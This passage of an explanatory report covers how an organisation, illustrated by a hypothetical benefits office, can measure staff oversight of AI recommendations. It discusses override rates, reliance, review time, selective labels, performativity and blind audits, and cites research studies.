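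But leaving them out means that both measures miss some errors. July had 120 more errors than January, and 60 of those were claims that both the officer and the AI initially got wrong. An office should therefore also report how often officers' initial judgments are right and how often they share the AI's mistakes.

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 a rate of over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies all eight combinations of initial judgment, advice and final decision. Under that scheme, July's 80 shared errors would be "detrimental reliance". Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on how reliance develops over time. A benefits office therefore has no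 published figure to adopt as its standard for experienced staff, and its own earlier months are a better comparison.

### What changes when the office asks first

Asking officers for an initial judgment before showing them the AI's advice changes the work being measured. An officer who has just typed "approve" may defend that answer, and another may type anything just to see the advice. Such low-effort answers would lower the accuracy of initial judgments and look like a loss of skill.

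Schoeffer and colleagues raise the possibility that people anchor on their first answer, and one of the experiments they re-analysed is consistent with this. In that experiment, Tejeda and colleagues had people classify everyday images with an AI's help. Those who had to answer before seeing the advice followed it less often, and were less accurate, than those who saw it from the start. Classifying images of animals and vehicles is very different from deciding benefit claims, and a pause to think might well help in other work. Still, an office that starts asking for initial judgments in March shouldn't treat a change in that month's override rate as evidence that its officers have changed.

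One solution is to ask for an initial judgment on a random 10% of claims. The office can then compare overrides and accuracy on those claims with the rest to see how much asking affects them. The drawback is that few of the sampled claims are informative. In a month like January, 100 sampled claims would include about 12 with a wrong initial judgment and right advice, and about 8 with a right initial judgment and wrong advice. The office would calculate relative self-reliance from only those 8 claims, and only after somebody had established the right answer to each.

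### When the AI's errors favour one answer

The kind of mistakes an AI makes can also change relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 members of the public to diagnose invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each person worked with two AIs, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. The researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each AI, so that both appeared equally accurate.

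Average relative AI reliance was 55% with the AI trained on balanced data, but only 12% with the one that named dengue too often. Relative self-reliance rose from 58% to 75%. The researchers think participants noticed the lopsided advice and began to disregard it, even when it was right. Half of all the advice was wrong and the participants were not clinicians, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an office, but its direction is still a reason for caution. If an update made the AI recommend denial too often for self-employed claimants and improved it elsewhere, its overall accuracy could stay at 90% while officers' reliance on it changed considerably. Separate figures for recommended approvals and recommended denials would help to reveal this.

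The same experiment casts doubt on using the initial judgment as a fixed baseline. Over the 60 cases with the unbalanced AI, participants increasingly answered "dengue" before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues added this analysis after registering their plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But if officers pick up an AI's tendencies in the same way, they will start to make its mistakes before seeing its advice. July's figures fit that pattern, with officers initially wrong on 80 of the 100 claims that the AI got wrong, compared with 20 in January.

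### Review time

Review time is most informative when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the file. Cigna's average review time was 1.2 seconds, and nobody can read a medical file that quickly. Longer times are much harder to interpret.

The average time officers spend on a claim can hide very quick decisions. If officers spend 15 minutes on each of 600 claims and 30 seconds on each of the other 400, the average is just over nine minutes, which is unlikely to raise concern. The share of claims that officers finish in under two minutes, 40% in this example, is a better guide. But a quick decision may still be sound, because an experienced officer can see at a glance that a claimant is above the age limit. The office should therefore compare times within each type of claim.

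Long decision times can also mislead. An officer may leave a file open during lunch, which inflates the recorded time. Hard claims also take longer and produce more errors, so slow decisions can be less accurate than fast ones even if taking care improves every one of them. An office would therefore be wrong to conclude from such figures that its staff should hurry.

The time officers spend on a claim after seeing the advice is a more useful measure than the total time. In the cleaner's case, the officer took eight minutes to reach an initial judgment and four more to decide after seeing the recommendation. Suppose that, over six months, officers kept spending eight minutes on the initial judgment but cut the time after the recommendation to ten seconds. That would be reasonable on claims where the AI agreed with them, but on claims where it disagreed, it would suggest that they were accepting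 its recommendation without going back to the documents.

### Reasons for overrides

The reasons officers record for overrides are better evidence about the AI than about the officers. Suppose that officers attributed 40 of January's 100 overrides to a payslip the AI misread, 25 to a document that arrived after it ran, and 35 to a different view of the evidence. The supplier can fix the misreading, which should lower the override rate. The 25 overrides based on newer documents reveal little about the officers' skill. Only the last 35 are clear differences of judgment, and an auditor would most want to read those.

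A log of override reasons covers only a tenth of the office's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. In January, 30 of the office's 60 errors were wrong overrides. The other 30 were AI errors that officers let through, and an auditor who reviewed only overrides would miss them. They were among 900 followed recommendations, so a random sample of 90 would include only about three.

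### Breakdowns by officer and type of claim

An office-wide override rate of 10% could mean that every officer overrides about one recommendation in ten, or that half of them never do and the other half override one in five. Averages hid a similar split in an experiment by von Felten and colleagues. With the balanced AI, 11 of the 46 participants mostly deferred to it, 7 mostly stuck to their own answers, and 20 did a reasonable amount of both. The group's two averages were 55% and 58%, which on their own would suggest that each person gave way about half the time.

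Comparing officers' overall override rates is fair only if they handle a similar mix of claims. Suppose that all officers override the AI on 5% of simple claims and 30% of awkward ones. January's 800 simple and 200 awkward claims then produce the 100 overrides seen earlier. An officer whose 100 claims include 20 awkward ones will override the AI 10 times. A specialist whose 100 claims include 80 awkward ones will do so 25 times, and could easily seem unusually prone to overriding the AI despite treating each type of claim exactly as everyone else does. Comparing officers' rates within each type of claim removes the problem.

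It also reduces the sample size. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who can't tell good advice from bad, and who follows 7 of 10 recommendations from a 70% accurate AI, has an 18% chance of outperforming it by luck. So an officer who did well on a dozen awkward claims may be skilled or just lucky.

### Reported trust

Surveys that ask staff how much they trust the AI are cheap and popular, but they measure attitudes rather than how much staff rely on the AI. An overloaded officer may distrust the AI and follow it anyway because checking takes too long.

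In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. Half of the participants also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in this group and 29.6% in the group without explanations, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was about 70% in both groups. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without, so a trust survey would not have shown the one change in behaviour that the experiment found. The Los Angeles caseworkers' guesses about their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy, which is another reason not to use people's opinions of an AI to measure how well they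 use it.

A trust survey is more useful when compared with what officers do. If trust and the override rate both fall, officers may be following advice they don't believe in, and a manager should ask about workload and pressure from supervisors.

### Whether a falling override rate means rubber-stamping

Regulators have good reason to worry about people who approve everything, because UK data protection law treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the person must take an active part and be more than a "rubber stamp". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier guidance that reviewers should check recommendations and not "routinely" apply them. Such guidance makes it easy to treat a low or falling override rate as a warning sign.

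A low override rate can show that officers are missing the AI's errors. If an office knows that its AI is wrong on about 100 claims in 1,000 and officers override only 10, at least 90 errors must have got through. Without knowing the error rate, the office can't tell whether overrides fell because officers are missing more errors or because the AI improved.

Suppose overrides fall from 100 in January to 67 in September. This could happen because a new model gives correct advice on 950 claims, while officers respond to good and bad advice as they did before. It could also happen because officers defer to the AI more often, even though the AI hasn't changed.

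| | January | September, if the AI improved | September, if officers give way more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 900 | 950 | 900 |
| Correct overrides | 70 | 35 | 47 |
| Wrong overrides | 30 | 32 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 47 | 73 |
| Initial disagreements with the AI | 200 | 167 | 200 |

The override rate is 6.7% in both versions, but errors fall by 13 when the AI improves and rise by 13 when officers give way more. A manager who responded to that rate by telling staff to challenge the AI more would be making a mistake if the AI had improved. Checking the share of overrides that are correct would mislead the manager further. That share drops from 70% to 52% when the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find, and stays at 70% when officers give way more.

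Officers' initial judgments help to separate the two explanations. Their disagreements with the AI fall from 200 to 167 if the AI has improved, but stay at 200 if officers are only deferring more. The switch fraction is less helpful because it rises in both cases, from 50% to 60% in the first and 67% in the second. A fall in disagreements doesn't prove that the AI improved, though, because officers who have picked up its habits will also disagree with it less.

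In the audit trail, a sudden drop on the day a new model version went live suggests that the AI changed, while a slow decline with shorter and shorter reviews after each contradiction suggests that the officers did. A run of simpler claims could produce either pattern. To decide between these explanations, the office has to check a sample of decisions, including ones where officers followed the advice.

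*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists correction rates, reasons for rejection and review time among the things to verify. It cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends combining these figures with reviews of individual cases. Officers in July overrode the AI as often as officers in January but made three times as many errors.

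### When staff have override targets

Once managers set a target for overrides, the override rate starts to measure compliance with that target. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, is a well-documented example. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. UnitedHealth described the algorithm as only a guide. But the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* recounts that the news site STAT found NaviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is less than five hours for an average predicted stay of 20 days.

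The target was 3% in 2022 and narrowed to 1% in 2023, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that NaviHealth had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage and that a lawsuit over the matter has no merit. Patients' families filed that suit in November 2023. By September 2026 it had survived a major challenge and the company had had to hand over internal information, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

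Whatever the court decides, close agreement between NaviHealth's predictions and the length of its patients' stays would be no evidence that the predictions were good. Staff who could lose their jobs for departing from a prediction would keep stays close to it even if the algorithm were poor.

A ceiling in the benefits office would have a similar effect. If managers allowed at most 50 overrides a month and January's officers cut correct and wrong ones in proportion, they would make 35 correct overrides and 15 wrong ones, and accuracy would fall from 94% to 92%. Accuracy would rise to 95% if they dropped all 30 wrong overrides and only 20 correct ones, but officers don't know which of their overrides are wrong when they make them.

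A minimum override rate is just as harmful, although it may appeal to an organisation that wants to prove its oversight is real. Suppose the office requires a 10% override rate and the AI's accuracy improves to 95%. At least half of the required overrides must then be wrong. Officers who were short of the quota at the end of the month would probably look for overrides that nobody would question, most obviously by approving claims the AI had recommended denying, since claimants don't appeal approvals. The office would appear to have strong oversight while paying more people who weren't entitled to the money.

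Speed targets can indirectly limit how often officers override the AI. If a claim takes 8 minutes when the officer follows the AI and 20 when the officer overrides it and writes a justification, each override uses time that could have gone to one and a half other claims. This gives an officer with a daily quota a reason to avoid overriding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the principle that overriding should not harm a person's career under a throughput metric, and the ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. The office could remove the time penalty by counting an override as two and a half claims towards the quota. Any higher credit would give officers who were behind on their quota a reason to override sound advice.

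## Judging decisions by their later outcomes

Later evidence can show whether some decisions were right, which override rates and review times can't. For example, tax records may reveal income that a claimant didn't declare, or a tribunal may overturn a denial. The office can then use the claim number in its audit trail to link each outcome to the AI's advice, the initial judgment and the final decision.

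The office needs to know whether claimants were eligible on the day of the decision, because someone who found a job in March may have been entitled to benefits in January. Even then, luck affects outcomes, for example when an officer accepts a convincing forged payslip. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as the decision-maker having the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that nobody deceived the office in January, so the 35 approved claimants who later prove to have been ineligible are the 35 wrong approvals.

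### Error rates, costs and probabilities

January's 60 errors produce four different error rates, depending on what the office divides by.

| Error rate | Calculation | January | Does the office need to know which denied claimants were eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 35 ÷ 700 | 5.0% | No |
| Share of denials that were wrong | 25 ÷ 300 | 8.3% | Yes |
| Share of ineligible claimants approved | 35 ÷ 310 | 11.3% | Yes |
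| Share of eligible claimants denied | 25 ÷ 690 | 3.6% | Yes |

The same 25 wrong denials appear as 8.3% in one row and 3.6% in another. A denied claimant deciding whether to appeal would want the first figure, and an eligible person about to apply would want the second.

An office can also weight errors by the harm they do. If it decides that a wrong denial is three times as harmful as a wrong approval, January's score is 35 + 3 × 25 = 110. The shift towards stronger proof of address, which left the total at 60 errors, would raise the score to 20 + 3 × 40 = 140. The people who choose the weight may not be the ones harmed by the errors. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that lenders lose money when a borrower defaults, whereas a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant.

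If officers state a probability as well as a decision, the office can calculate a Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the claimant was eligible and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An officer who puts the chance of eligibility at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claimant proves eligible and 0.9² = 0.81 if not. An officer who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

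If officers gave each of January's 700 approved claims a 95% chance of being eligible, they would score 0.048. If they instead gave 99% to 600 claims, of which 6 proved ineligible, and 71% to the other 100, of which 29 proved ineligible, their score would improve to 0.038. Both cases include 35 wrong approvals, but in the second the officers knew which claims were doubtful. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, because an officer who believes the chance is 80% can expect 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by saying 100%. As with override rates, the office should compare scores within each type of claim.

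### When outcomes arrive late

Suppose that tax records reach the office six months after each decision, so it learns about January's wrong approvals in July. At the start of April, the office replaced version 3.2 of the AI with version 4.0. If a manager counts errors in the month they are discovered, July will show 35 wrong approvals and the new version will appear to be at fault. Grouping errors by decision date and model version avoids this mistake, but the July results still describe version 3.2, which the office no longer uses.

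Recent months also tend to look better than they are, because some of their errors have not yet come to light. Suppose other checks revealed 10 of January's 35 wrong approvals within three months, and by July the office knows of all 35 from January and 16 from April. April's error count is higher than January's was at the same age, even though it is lower than January's current total. Comparing months at the same age gives the office a warning three months before April's full results arrive. The warning is imperfect, since errors that surface quickly may differ from those that take longer.

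### What nobody learns about denied claims

In the selective labels problem, a decision determines which outcomes are observed. The office finds out that 35 of its 700 approved claimants were ineligible, but nobody learns whether the 300 denied claimants were eligible. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them.

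D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that an AI would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, the company had no repayment record to check.

The observed outcomes still put limits on January's total error rate:

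- If all 300 denied claimants were ineligible, the office made only the 35 errors it knows about, or 3.5%.
- If all 300 were eligible, it made 335 errors, or 33.5%.

The true figure is 6%, but the office can't determine that from its data. The gap between the limits is 30 percentage points because the office denied 30% of its claims. Officers denied those claims because they looked different, so the office can't safely assume that denials are wrong as often as approvals, 5% of the time. That assumption would give 15 wrong denials when there were 25.

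Missing outcomes can also make a decline in decision quality look like an improvement. With the stricter demands for proof of address, the error rate among approvals, which is the only one the office can see, falls from 5% to 3% (20 of 670), although officers wrongly deny 15 more people. A manager who judged officers by that rate would reward them for denying doubtful claims.

### Filling the gap, and what it costs

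The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the claims that officers would deny. If the office did this for 5% of January's 300 denials, it would see 15 more outcomes, and one or two of those claimants would prove eligible. Over a year, it would see 180 outcomes, and about 15 of those claimants would prove eligible. The office could then estimate that roughly 5% to 13% of its denials were wrong, instead of 0% to 100%.

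In return, it would knowingly pay about 14 ineligible people a month, which the law may not allow. Under the same policy, a bail court would release people whom a judge considered dangerous. A benefits office has a cheaper alternative, because staff can investigate whether a claimant is eligible without paying the claim. A lender can't investigate whether somebody would have repaid a loan they never received.

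The sample can be weighted towards some cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on bounding rare, large losses, ranks cases by how much uncertainty revealing each outcome would remove relative to its cost. An office following that idea might sample more of the awkward claims, where it knows least about its denials.

An office can compare strict and lenient decision-makers without deliberately approving claims it should reject. Suppose instead that the office splits its January claims at random between two teams.

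| What the office can see | Strict team | Lenient team |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 500 | 500 |
| Approved claimants who prove eligible | 327 | 338 |
| Approved claimants who prove ineligible | 13 | 22 |
| Denied claimants | 160 | 140 |

If both teams received the same number of eligible claimants, the strict team must have denied 11 more of them than the lenient team did. It also made 9 fewer wrong approvals, so it made 2 more errors overall. The comparison shows how many more wrong denials the strict team made, but not how many either team made. The strict team actually made 18 and the lenient team 7, but 108 and 97 would also fit the table. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that, by the same logic, randomising who gets AI advice allows a comparison of decisions made with and without it.

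However, random allocation makes the teams' claims equal only on average. With 500 claims each, the teams' numbers of eligible claimants would typically differ by chance by about 12, so the office would need many months of data to trust a difference of 11. If awkward claims go to specialists, the comparison doesn't work.

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, which gives researchers large samples of this kind. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used such data to study judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

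The remaining option is to report the upper and lower limits. A range of 3.5% to 33.5% doesn't overstate what is known, but it is too wide to be much use to a manager. The limits are often tighter when comparing officers with the AI alone, because when both chose to deny a claim, they are either both right or both wrong, so that claim doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose that 60 of January's 100 overrides turned a recommended denial into an approval. The office later learns that 45 of those claimants were eligible and 15 were not, so officers made 30 more right decisions than the AI on these claims. The other 40 turned a recommended approval into a denial, and their outcomes are missing, so officers could have gained or lost up to 40 right decisions on them. Their overall advantage over the AI is therefore between −10 and +70. The true figure, which the office doesn't know, is +40. The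 office can't quite rule out that its officers made things worse, but it has learned much more than it did about the total error rate. D'Amour's general rule is that when both kinds of error count equally, the width of the range is twice the share of cases that the person refused and the AI would have accepted.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used such limits to compare the Wisconsin judge with the risk tool alone, although the tool never decided a case. The limits were enough to show that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors for two of the three outcomes they studied, failing to appear in court and new violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite about overrides. The courts and tools were different, so either result may not apply to another organisation's staff.

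When no investigation could recover a missing outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses clinicians' judgments of what would have happened and treats those judgments as imperfect.

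### When acting on a prediction prevents the outcome

Even an observed outcome can mislead if somebody acted on the prediction, because the action may have changed the outcome. Researchers call this effect performativity. Suppose the office's AI flags 100 approved claims as likely to lead to an overpayment, and 60 of them would do so if nobody intervened. Officers phone all 100 claimants and prevent 50 of the overpayments. Only 10 then occur, so 10% of the flags appear correct, although 60% were.

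*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how to monitor a medical model whose predictions affect treatment. The model predicts how likely a patient is to have a complication under standard care. Clinicians give preventive treatment to patients with high predicted risk, so nobody can observe whether those patients would have had the complication without it. An obvious solution is to monitor only the untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment hasn't altered.

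An error rate measured only on untreated patients can change even when the model doesn't. In a hypothetical hospital, a model predicts complications for 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, half of those 200 would have a complication, and so would 5% of the other 800. The model would therefore be wrong about 100 high-risk and 40 low-risk patients, an error rate of 14%. Once clinicians trust the model, they treat 150 of the high-risk patients. Among the 850 left untreated, the model is wrong about 65, or 7.6%. If clinicians later lost confidence and treated fewer patients, the rate would rise and set off a false alarm.

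Feng and colleagues' answer is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. If the model gives a group of patients a 50% risk, about half of those left untreated should have the complication, whether clinicians treat most of the group or only a few. Monitoring for a change in this relationship remains valid if either of two conditions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitoring includes, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
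- **Time-constant selection bias.** Clinicians may use information that nobody recorded, so untreated patients may be healthier than the rest, but the size of that difference stays the same over time.

The second condition works because a constant bias cancels out. Suppose untreated patients with a predicted risk of 50% have complications 40% of the time, while the rate for the whole group would be 50%. If the untreated rate later rises to 55%, the whole-group rate must have risen to 65%. The office monitoring the model doesn't know either whole-group rate, but it can see the 15-point rise. If the model is retrained during monitoring, the retraining data must be kept separate from the monitoring data.

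Outcomes alone can't confirm that either condition holds. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues violated the second condition by having clinicians rely more on an unrecorded factor at the moment the model's performance declined. The chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated.

They also simulated three levels of trust in the model. With no trust, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. With calibrated trust, clinicians treated patients at a rate equal to the predicted risk, so one in ten patients with a 90% risk stayed untreated and available for monitoring. With over-trust, clinicians treated nearly everyone above 50% and almost nobody below. More trust substantially delayed detection of the model's decline when the decline was concentrated among high-risk patients, because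 the patients who would have revealed the problem were being treated. Trust made little difference, and may even have sped up detection, when the decline affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally. Growing reliance on AI in a benefits office could also hide the AI's decline, but only if the decline affects the cases that staff act on.

The researchers then applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. The alarm went off in late 2020, and the data suggested that the change had begun in May. By then the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm couldn't distinguish between these causes. The method also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately, so an office that waits six months for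 tax records couldn't use it unchanged.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) knew of no other work on monitoring under performativity, where a model's predictions influence the outcomes it is trying to predict. They simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, with a follow-up appointment as the treatment. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment detected a decline in the model's performance fastest in some scenarios but was among the slowest in others. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the decline concerned the treatment option that clinicians otherwise chose less often. Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, checking for overconfident predictions consistently detected a decline best.

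Hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed risk score, which leaves no comparable untreated patients. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) consider pausing the treatment temporarily, but a hospital might then have to furlough the team that provides it. A randomised trial avoids the pause, but it is complex and expensive, and the usual analysis uses only the untreated half of the patients. Chen and colleagues reweight the treated half so that it can be used too, which led to better choices between models in their tests.

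*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, also describes permanent hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions are altering outcomes, which an organisation could repeat periodically on a small batch of cases. Selective labels and performativity can occur together, as when a lender's policy changes how applicants behave and the lender never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that in such cases, learning only from accepted applicants can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one the lender should have reached.

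### Appeals, complaints and reversals

Because data on true outcomes arrives slowly and is incomplete, organisations often count appeals, complaints or reversed decisions instead. These proxies depend on somebody noticing an error and acting on it.

Suppose that 10 of January's 25 wrongly denied claimants appeal and 8 win. The office records 8 reversals from 300 denials, or 2.7%, although 8.3% of the denials were wrong. If it then encloses an appeal form with every denial letter, 20 wrongly denied claimants might appeal and 16 might win. Reversals would double even though officers were deciding as before. Reversals also exclude wrong approvals, which claimants don't appeal.

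Appeals are still useful for setting a minimum error rate. If the tribunal was right in the 8 cases, the office knows of at least 43 errors, which raises that minimum from 3.5% to 4.3%. But an auditor should check each reversal against the file as it stood when the officer decided. Complaints reflect the quality of decisions less directly, because a claimant may complain about a rude letter that contains a correct decision, or accept a wrong decision without complaining.

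Software companies have a similar proxy, the revert rate, which is the share of code changes that somebody later undoes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, active developers were proposing an average of 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2. The share that were reverts fell slightly, so by that measure quality had not declined.

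Review had changed considerably, however. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and most of the increase was in approvals without comment.

He and colleagues take the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out harm to quality. The revert rate doesn't count defects that developers fix in other ways, failures in service, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The number of reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of changes. Rapid growth in the number of changes can also lower the revert rate. If a company merges 100 changes one month and 200 the next, and reverts 2% of each month's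 changes a month later, the second month will have two reverts, only 1% of its changes.

The revert rate also calls for caution because people can undo only the mistakes they find. If fewer people read the code, errors may stay in place longer and the revert rate may look better as a result. The company's figures can't show whether this happened, but review has become thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

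The benefits office could see the same pattern if its officers stopped explaining denials properly. Claimants would find it harder to spot mistakes, appeals would fall, and the reversal rate would improve. To guard against this, the office should report how many decisions were reviewed alongside how many were reversed, and review a random sample as well as the decisions people contest.

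## Re-deciding past cases from the record

An office that waits for appeals or tax records to reveal errors finds some late and never finds others. It can also ask auditors to re-decide past claims, using each file as it stood on the day of the first decision. This is a blind re-review if the auditors can't see the AI's advice, the first decision or the outcome. It covers denials as well as approvals, and the office can start it as soon as the month ends.

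### Drawing the sample

Suppose the auditors have time to re-decide 250 of January's 1,000 claims. The office sends them all 100 of the overrides and a random sample of 150 from the 900 claims on which officers followed the AI.

Reviewing only overrides and complaints would miss many of the errors that the officer and the AI share, though it would take less work. Of January's 35 wrong approvals, 20 came from officers following the AI, so they would produce neither an override nor a complaint. Even if every wrongly denied claimant complained, the office would find at most 40 of its 60 errors.

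A computer should pick the 150 claims, because a manager might avoid the awkward ones. The office should then shuffle the two groups together so that auditors can't recognise an override by its place in the pile.

### What the auditors see

The audit trail supplies the file and the rules as they stood when the decision was made. Before the auditors get the file, someone has to remove the AI's recommendation, the officer's judgments and reasons, and everything that arrived after the decision. It is easy to miss documents that reveal the decision, such as a copy of the denial letter or a payment record.

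The income figure that the AI extracted also has to be removed. An auditor who starts from the inflated total in the cleaner's file will probably deny the claim too, while one who starts from the payslips and the employer's letter is more likely to notice the mistake.

Auditors also need an option besides "approve" and "deny", because some files don't contain enough information to decide. If the officer should have asked for a bank statement and didn't, either decision would have been premature. The office should settle in advance whether to count such claims as errors.

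Blinding can make a justified override look wrong. An officer may have overridden the AI because of something a claimant said on the phone that nobody put in the file. To address this, the office can show auditors the officer's reasons after the auditors have committed to an answer, and keep both their first and revised answers.

### Why the auditors work blind

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning what it was. Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that people who review past diagnoses are as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else.

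Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in four written cases. Each doctor was randomly assigned to read that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who didn't know the outcome called the care adequate, compared with 88% of those who read about a good outcome and 44% of those who read about a bad one. Doctors who knew about the bad outcome also put its probability at 32% on average, while those who didn't know the outcome put it at 15%. Knowing the outcome made no difference in a headache case in which the care was excellent, so hiding outcomes from reviewers may matter most when the quality of a decision is debatable.

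Thinking harder doesn't seem to reduce outcome bias much. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors mark trainee doctors' reasoning in six invented cases. The trainee always overlooked the same alternative diagnosis, but in half of the cases a supervisor read, the patient recovered anyway. The same reasoning got an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient didn't, and the pass mark is 6. The supervisors then wrote detailed feedback and marked the trainee again, but their marks hardly changed.

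Hiding the outcome isn't enough, because auditors can also anchor on the first decision, starting from it and not moving far enough away. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Joann Elmore and colleagues, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), in which 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 skin biopsies and then diagnosed them again at least a year later. The second time, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for some biopsies, chosen to be more or less severe than their own earlier one. Participants were 52% more likely to move to a more severe diagnosis after seeing a more severe one than after seeing none, and 38% more likely to move to a milder diagnosis after seeing a milder one. Some participants gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing a different one.

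Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that earlier diagnoses tended to sway even specialists who had said they were not influenced by them at all. An office therefore can't rely on auditors' assurances that they will ignore the original decision. The researchers concluded that specialists should not see the first opinion if the aim is an independent one.

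In January's review, an auditor who saw the officer's decision would tend to confirm it and find too few errors, while an auditor who knew that a claimant had won an appeal would tend to find fault even with a reasonable denial. These two biases won't reliably cancel out, because they apply to different claims.

### Two auditors and their disagreements

Blind auditors still make mistakes, and these distort the results more when real errors are rare. Suppose that officers wrongly decided 5 of the 150 sampled claims on which they followed the AI, and that an auditor working alone misjudges one claim in 20. The auditor will find nearly all of the 5 errors but will also mark about 7 of the 145 right decisions as wrong, so the review will report about 12 errors instead of 5. If two auditors decide each claim separately and a third decides when they differ, only about one right decision will be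 marked as wrong. This assumes that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because all three may misjudge the same confusing claim.

Comparing the two auditors' answers also shows how well they apply the same standard. Suppose each approves 70% of the 250 claims and they agree on 225 of them, or 90%. Two people who approved 70% of claims at random would both approve 49% and both deny 9%, so they would agree on 58% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the auditors achieved:

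Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76

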